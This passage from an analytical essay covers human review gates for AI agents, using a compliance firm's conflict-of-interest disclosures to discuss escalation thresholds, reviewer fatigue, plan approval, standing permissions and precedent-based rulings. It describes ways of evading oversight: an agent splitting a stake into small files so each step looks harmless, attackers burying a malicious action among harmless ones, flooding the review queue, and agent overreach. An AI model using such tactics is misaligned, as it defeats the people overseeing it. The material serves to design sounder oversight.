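| Review it | c + pmL |

Review costs less than letting the action run when c + pmL < pL, which means that p must be more than c/((1 − m)L). It costs less than blocking when c + pmL < (1 − p)B, which means that p must be less than (B − c)/(B + mL). Review is therefore the best choice when

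c/((1 − m)L) < p < (B − c)/(B + mL).

Below this range the action should simply run, and above it the gate should block the action without asking. Suppose L is $10,000, B is $50 and c is $2 (invented figures). The range then depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Share of forbidden actions missed (m) | Review is best for p between |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect reviewer) | 0.0002 and 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 and 0.087 |
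| 0.5 | 0.0004 and 0.0095 |
| 0.83 (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 0.0012 and 0.0057 |
| 0.864 (the testers overall) | 0.0015 and 0.0055 |
| 0.95 (the testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.0040 and 0.0050 |

A perfect reviewer is worth consulting about almost anything. A reviewer like the average tester is worth consulting only when the chance of a violation is between about 0.15% and 0.55%. If the reviewer misses about 96% of violations, one of the other two choices is always better than review, whatever the chance of a violation.

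The upper limit falls so fast because blocking is cheap in this example. If an action has a 10% chance of being forbidden, letting it run costs $1,000 on average, blocking it costs $45, and a perfect review costs $2. A review by the average tester costs $866, nearly all of it from violations she would approve.

For the $12,000 conflict, "blocking" the closure means sending a disclosure that may not be necessary. A borderline conflict has no settled status, so p is the chance that whoever has the final say, such as a regulator, would call it material. If p is 0.5, disclosing costs $25 on average, and asking the officer is cheaper only if she misses fewer than about one in 200 of the conflicts that the regulator would call material. On these figures, the firm should usually disclose without asking her.

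The result changes if blocking is expensive. Suppose the agent proposes a payment, L is still $10,000, and wrongly stopping the payment costs $5,000. At p = 0.5, blocking costs $2,500 on average, and review is worthwhile even if the officer misses almost half of the forbidden payments. The officer's time is most valuable on cases where both kinds of mistake are expensive. The firm's estimate of B for an unnecessary disclosure should also include more than postage if clients have started to ignore their disclosures.

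Choosing among three actions by their expected losses is an old idea. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a doubtful input. Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions derives two thresholds from the losses of accepting, rejecting and deferring. The rule for a perfect reviewer is a simple case of this approach, and m accounts for the possibility that the reviewer makes a mistake.

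The formula treats c as fixed, but each review may also make the next one worse. The testers' catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts. If the prompts caused that fall and it was steady, each one cost 0.24 points. Suppose the officer has 50 more files to read, 1% of them are forbidden, and each violation costs $10,000. One extra prompt then adds 50 × 0.01 × 0.0024 × $10,000 = $12 of expected loss on the later files, six times the $2 that the review itself costs. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a firm that counts only reviewers' wages will escalate too much. (A ruling can also have benefits beyond the case itself, which the formula leaves out.)

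### Batching similar cases

The officer can save time by reviewing related files together. Suppose she spends 90 seconds of each two-minute review recalling the rule and the client's background, and 30 seconds on the file itself. Ten separate reviews would take 20 minutes, but ten related files in one sitting would take six and a half, because she recalls the rule and background only once. She can also compare the files, so she is less likely to call a $12,000 stake material and then pass a $20,000 one.

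Batching adds delay, so it suits disclosures better than payments, and each batch has to reach her before the earliest deadline in it. A button that approves the whole batch also makes careless approval easier. A strange case is easy to miss among nine ordinary ones, so the router should separately send cases like the fund partly owned by the model company.

### Approving plans instead of steps

A person who approves single steps may lack the information to judge them, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, that information may lie outside the action on the screen. For instance, when the agent split a $2,000 shareholding into four files of $500, each of the four steps looked harmless. If the officer had been shown the plan "open one file for each of the adviser's accounts", he or she would have had a chance to object.

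People also seem to read plans more critically than individual permission requests. In Claude Code, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap is probably unrelated to safety, because a user may reject a plan to get a different design. Still, the high rejection rate for plans suggests that users consider them rather than respond by reflex.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes plan review as one of several ways agent platforms are moving beyond simple approval or rejection. Another is to let the person change the proposed action, so the officer could correct a disclosure instead of rejecting it and waiting for another attempt.

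A plan can't include facts that the agent discovers later, so the officer's approval shouldn't cover a file whose recorded stake changes afterwards. Agents can also do more than anyone asked without breaking a permission rule, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported. So the gate still has to check each step against both the specification and the approved plan, and escalate steps that fit neither. A vague plan such as "tidy up the conflict files" would save the officer many prompts but leave the gate with almost nothing to check.

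### Remembered approvals

Many products offer an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues object that such choices silently widen what the agent may do, and that nothing in current products narrows it again. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

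*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that users who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked less overreach than users of two other designs, although only one of those differences was statistically reliable. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under the policies, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 when the system asked them, as their own rules required.

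Learning rules from past clicks is riskier still. If the officer approved thirty closures on a Friday afternoon because she wanted to go home, a system that learned from them would turn her fatigue into policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about permission systems that adapt to a user's history. A remembered approval should therefore cover a narrow class of cases and expire after a while. At the firm, a rule to close every file under $3,000 because the officer has approved many of them would in effect move the lower threshold from $500 to $3,000, which nobody should do with a click. (A reasoned ruling that serves as a precedent is different from a remembered click.)

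### Escalation budgets

A firm can also decide how many files the officer can read carefully in a day and escalate no more than that. It then has to choose which files she sees. By the formula, the benefit of reviewing a case is the cost of the better alternative minus the cost of review:

min(pL, (1 − p)B) − (c + pmL).

Sorting the files by how likely they are to be forbidden would give a different order. With the earlier figures and an officer who misses 5% of violations, reviewing a file with a 0.5% chance of being forbidden saves about $45, while reviewing one with a 5% chance saves only about $20. Review saves less on the riskier file because the gate can already handle it fairly well by blocking it.

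Limiting escalation also offers some protection against an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones, because the reviewer was tired. A gate that escalated 26% of routine actions did not let it through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded against both gates.

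If the gate approves files over the limit, an agent can avoid review by filling the queue. If the gate refuses them, as it would after a timeout, the agent gains nothing by filling the queue, but legitimate work also stops. AWS suggests a middle tier in which medium-risk actions go ahead and someone receives a notice. This is reasonable for actions the firm can undo, but it gives up part of the gate guarantee.

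### Checking the reviewer

Staffing changes can also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval, and watching for changes in how often reviewers accept the agent's proposals. At the firm, an adviser's own manager shouldn't rule on her conflicts of interest if his bonus depends on her sales.

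Acceptance rates are ambiguous because they also rise when the agent improves. Planted cases, like the ones Anthropic used, measure m more directly. A planted file needs a known answer, which a borderline case doesn't have, so the firm could use old files that several officers studied without time pressure and all called material. If the officer approved closing 20 of 100 such files over a year, her miss rate would be about 20%, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 29%. At a 20% miss rate, and with the $10,000, $50 and $2 used above, review would pay only for actions with less than about a 2.3% chance of being forbidden.

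## Do human rulings settle the open cases?

Even a rested officer with plenty of time has to decide whether a $12,000 stake is material. Her answer determines what the agent does with that file, but it may not settle what the disclosure rule required or what should happen to the next file.

### Finding an answer or making one

On one view, whose best-known defender is Ronald Dworkin, the rule already contains an answer and the officer has to find it. As Heydari and Leowald summarize him, we learn what the law is through interpretation, by looking for the values that justify a legal practice. The officer would therefore ask why advisers have to disclose conflicts. If the reason is that clients should be able to discount advice from someone with a stake in it, she would ask whether a client would want to discount this advice.

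Hart thought that no such answer exists in the penumbra. The officer exercises discretion by choosing between results the rule leaves open, though she still needs good reasons for her choice.

If an open case already has a right answer, the officer can be wrong even when all her colleagues agree with her, and the firm can sensibly ask how accurate she is. On Hart's view, a ruling on an open case has no earlier answer to match, but it can still be bad, for example if she ignores the client's circumstances or treats two identical files differently. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* points out that a game scorer's decision is final, but the scoring rule still applies to him, so he can make mistakes. Likewise, an officer who called a $60,000 stake immaterial would be wrong on either view, because that case was never open.

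The two views also suggest different people for the job. Someone who finds an answer needs expertise in the rule and its purpose, while someone who makes one needs authority, because she is adding to the rule and the people affected may ask who gave her that power. The compliance officer has some expertise and some authority, but she doesn't speak for the regulator. If she rules that the $12,000 conflict is immaterial, she extends the firm's specification, but the regulator can still disagree.

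Authority is harder to find for the rules that AI developers write for their own models. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that legal rulemaking comes with elections, judicial review and public records, while writing principles for models has no comparable safeguards. Asking the public for principles does not supply these safeguards. When about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an Anthropic project, one proposal was that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs.

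A firm doesn't have to choose between Hart and Dworkin, but it should record each ruling as a named person's decision, with reasons. Dovier and colleagues do something like this in their software for Italian criminal law. In Italy, past judgments are suggestions and do not become part of the legal code. The program therefore marks every rule it learned from a judgment, so users can tell whether an outcome rests on the code alone or also on earlier cases.

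### Do people agree on borderline cases?

If two officers would rule differently on the same file, the client's result depends on which officer opens it. This is a problem on either view of rulings.

People sometimes agree fairly well on borderline cases. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts separately labelled the agents' outputs as safe, unsafe or a mere failure to do the task. They agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases. Kappa was about 0.75, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.57 to 0.91) because the sample was small. A third expert adjudicated afterwards.

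Psychiatrists agreed with each other much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three of them to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same calibrated rubric of eight safety and quality factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

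In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of good practice, but the accounts differed. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another stressed cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that combining such ratings into one label gives an arithmetic compromise that erases the philosophies behind them. Adding more raters would not help if they also brought different philosophies. The replies were not a sample of borderline cases, so the figures don't measure how often people disagree about such cases.

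Materiality probably lies between the two studies. An officer can see the stake and the client's details, much as the phone experts could see what the agent did, but she may also have a general view about how much protection clients need.

People may also disagree about whether a case is open. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators labelled 27,819 items "allow", "warn", "review" or "refuse", and agreed on 85.5%. When both chose a middle label ("warn" or "review"), they chose the same one 91% of the time. But only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between those two labels. In the other 87%, at least one annotator had chosen "allow" or "refuse".

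### Written rules with models as judges

Two studies of written rules for AI systems cover far more cases, but both used language models as judges. Their results show how much room the wording leaves for interpretation, which may differ from how often people would disagree.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in the documents that tell models how to behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. They collected over 410,000 such scenarios and gave them to twelve models. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value,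 and used the spread of scores to measure disagreement.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed unless a majority judged it compliant.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
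| The whole pool | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those where the twelve models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those where the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the problem is probably in the specification, since a clear one should allow at least one of them. Some failures came from conflicting principles. The specification requires models to assume good intentions but also restricts harmful information, so for some research requests, both helping and refusing violate a principle. Defining a word more carefully would not resolve the conflict, because someone has to decide which principle takes priority.

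The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 72.3% of answers on average, and kappa for all three was 0.42. One dispute was over a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. o3 rated this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude judged that the omission itself violated the accuracy requirement. The models date from 2025 and the scenarios were deliberately hard, so neither the failure rates nor the kappa should carry over to ordinary use.

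He and colleagues studied 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, that happened in more than 85%.

The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by rewriting five rules. This time one model played twelve readers, each with a different method of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading the words narrowly or following the rule's purpose. The measure was entropy:

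H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of readers who give each answer. It is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413, about what we would see if one reader in twelve dissented every time. After a rewrite that told the model to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm", it fell to 0.033. The other four rules also ended below 0.1.

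The study used human annotators only to check whether the rewriting had changed the meaning. Most of the seven saw no substantial change in the versions the researchers selected, but some of the gain may still come from weaker duties. For example, a duty to respect everyone's privacy became a duty not to infringe it, which a soup recipe clearly meets even though it is hard to say whether the recipe respects anyone's privacy.

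He and his colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rulemaker intended. For example, the programmer's formula "$10,000 or more" would have an entropy of zero.

### How one ruling settles other cases

A person's ruling can make later decisions more consistent without rewriting the rule. In common law systems, courts generally have to follow earlier decisions. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, treats precedent as a kind of logic that constrains later courts but leaves them some freedom in new circumstances. The basic idea is that a ruling also settles every case that is at least as strong for the same side.

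For a conflict c, let M(c) be the reasons for calling it material and N(c) the reasons against. If an officer rules that c is material, the ruling also makes a later conflict d material when

M(c) ⊆ M(d) and N(d) ⊆ N(c).

In words, d has all of c's reasons for materiality and no additional reasons against it. If c was ruled immaterial, the same test applies with M and N swapped.

For ordinary shareholdings that differ only in size, a larger stake is a stronger reason. Suppose the officer rules that an $8,000 stake is material and later that a $2,000 stake is not:

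| Version | Ruling added | Closing without disclosure is permitted | Undetermined | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Up to $500 | $500 to $50,000 | From $50,000 |
| 2 | $8,000 is material | Up to $500 | $500 to $8,000 | From $8,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 is immaterial | Up to $2,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 | From $8,000 |

Two rulings have narrowed the open range from $49,500 to $6,000, and the officer no longer needs to judge the $12,000 stake. The number of escalated files may fall much less if most stakes are between $2,000 and $8,000.

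The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in this way. Canavotto's talk *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023) presents the approach as a method for machine ethics in general. It appeals to the firm because nobody has to define "material" in advance, since the specification is built up from decisions on particular files.

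If cases differ in only one respect, a few rulings can settle most of them. Suppose 300 borderline conflicts differ only in the size of the stake and arrive in random order, and the officer always draws the line at the same place. The nth conflict needs a ruling only if its stake is closer to her line than every earlier stake on the same side. The chance of that is at most 2/n (1/n that it is the closest so far below the line, plus 1/n that it is the closest so far above it). Adding 2/n over all 300 conflicts gives about 12.6, so she would write fewer than 13 rulings on average.

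### Cases that differ in many respects

Real conflicts differ in other ways. Suppose the client in the $8,000 case was a retired teacher, while the next adviser holds $9,000 and her client is a pension fund with its own analysts. The stake is larger and the client is less vulnerable, so the first ruling doesn't settle the second case. One of the main philosophical problems about precedent is when two cases count as the same, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*.

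The difficulty grows quickly with the number of respects. If cases vary independently in k respects, the chance that one random case is at least as strong as another in all of them is 1/2ᵏ. On average, a single ruling can't settle a larger share of cases than that:

| Respects in which cases differ | Largest share of other cases one ruling settles, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3% |
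| 10 | 0.1% |

With ten respects, even 300 rulings would settle less than 30% of new cases. (The share falls more slowly if some respects have only two possible values, because many cases then tie.)

The officer can make a ruling cover more cases by stating which reasons decided it, as the court did in Horty's moped example. Suppose a file records an $8,000 stake, a client who relied entirely on the adviser, and that the adviser's brother works for the company. If the officer writes that the stake and the client's reliance were enough, her ruling also covers later cases where no brother works for the company, so it will do more damage if she was wrong.

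Heydari and Leowald expect open texture to shrink as precedents accumulate. That seems right for reasons that have already come up, but agents will keep meeting new ones. For example, no number of rulings about shareholdings will settle the case of the fund partly owned by the company behind the agent's model, because that case involves a reason nobody has weighed.

### When two rulings conflict

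Suppose one officer rules that an $8,000 stake is material, and a colleague who hasn't seen that ruling decides that a $9,000 stake, in an otherwise identical case, is not. The first ruling forbids closing a file without a disclosure if the stake is $8,000 or more, while the second permits it if the stake is $9,000 or less. Closing a file with an $8,500 stake and no disclosure would then be both forbidden and permitted, and the gate guarantee depends on this never happening.

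The firm can't set aside the overlap and keep the rest of both rulings. If the first officer was wrong, stakes well above $9,000 may also be immaterial, and if the second was wrong, stakes well below $8,000 may also be material. Until someone with authority over both officers decides, the firm should not use either ruling to settle other files automatically. A third ruling on $8,500 doesn't help, because either answer contradicts one of the first two.

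Software can at least detect the conflict. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language for statutes, in which a general rule can have exceptions. If two exceptions apply at once, the program returns a conflict error instead of choosing one. Heydari and Leowald treat that error as a sign that the statute needs human interpretation. The firm could run a similar check before accepting any ruling as a precedent.

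### Keeping the proofs up to date

Each accepted precedent changes the specification, so the firm must check which of its proofs still hold. If rulings only settle open cases, the permitted and forbidden sets can grow but never shrink. An agent that met the strict reading still meets it, because everything it does was already clearly permitted.

A proof that an agent meets the lenient reading may stop holding after a human ruling, even if the agent hasn't changed. Before any rulings, an agent that disclosed stakes of $10,000 or more met that reading, because it always disclosed the clearly material ones. Once someone rules that $8,000 is material, the same agent breaks the rule whenever it closes a $9,000 file without a disclosure.

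The tests in the gate need checking too. Raising the permitted limit to $2,000 is harmless if the gate adds up an adviser's accounts. If it tests each account separately, an agent could now hide an $8,000 stake in four files instead of sixteen.

Benzmüller and colleagues organize this kind of work in layers, with the logic at the bottom, the formalized norms above it and the applications on top. They expect several rounds of revision, in which a problem in an application may lead the designers to revise the norms or even the logic. At the firm, precedents belong in the middle layer, so adding one means rerunning the checks on the applications above it.

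The firm should also number each version of the specification and record which version the gate used for each action. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a $9,000 file closed in March cannot tell whether the gate failed or the $8,000 ruling was not made until April. The record should also show which closures relied on a precedent. Although these closures need no new ruling, they depend on an earlier one, so they don't belong in certified coverage.

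### Do rulings harden early mistakes?

Precedent makes officers consistent partly by giving more power to whoever rules first. Suppose one officer would draw the line at $5,000 and her colleague would draw it at $15,000. If she rules first, on a $6,000 stake, every stake from $6,000 up becomes material. If he rules first, on a $12,000 stake, every stake up to $12,000 becomes immaterial. The same two people could give the firm different rules depending on which file arrived first. A single careless approval could also bind later rulings.

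Lawyers usually reply that a higher authority can overrule a bad precedent, and that a later court can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case that justifies another result. Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that distinguishing is hard to explain if precedents are rules. On his account, later courts must treat the earlier decision as correct on the reasons in that case, but can decide differently when the reasons are different.

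The reply is weaker for an automated gate. In court, the losing side has a lawyer who looks for differences from the earlier case. Once the gate treats every stake up to $2,000 as immaterial, it closes those files without showing them to anyone, so nobody can distinguish them from the earlier case. The precedent then becomes the kind of rule that Lamond says it isn't. A ruling that wrongly calls small stakes material is easier to notice, because it produces unnecessary disclosures that clients may complain about.

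The firm can restore some of what a court provides. The officer's ruling could decide the file at once but become a precedent only after a second officer has considered the same file without seeing her answer. *Guarding with Judgment* went further in its annotation process, sending 932 items to adjudication even though both people agreed, because a model had reached a different result. The gate could also apply a precedent only when every reason recorded in the new file had come up in the old one, and escalate all other files. This would catch the adviser's brother if the file mentions him, but it can't catch a reason that nobody thought to record. To find such reasons, officers have to keep reading a sample of the files the gate closes.

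Overruling also comes too late for some clients. If a senior officer decides after six months that a $2,000 stake was material after all, the firm can use the version record to find and reopen the files the gate closed under the old ruling. But the rule entitled those clients to a disclosure within three business days, and many will have acted on the advice by the time the ruling changes.
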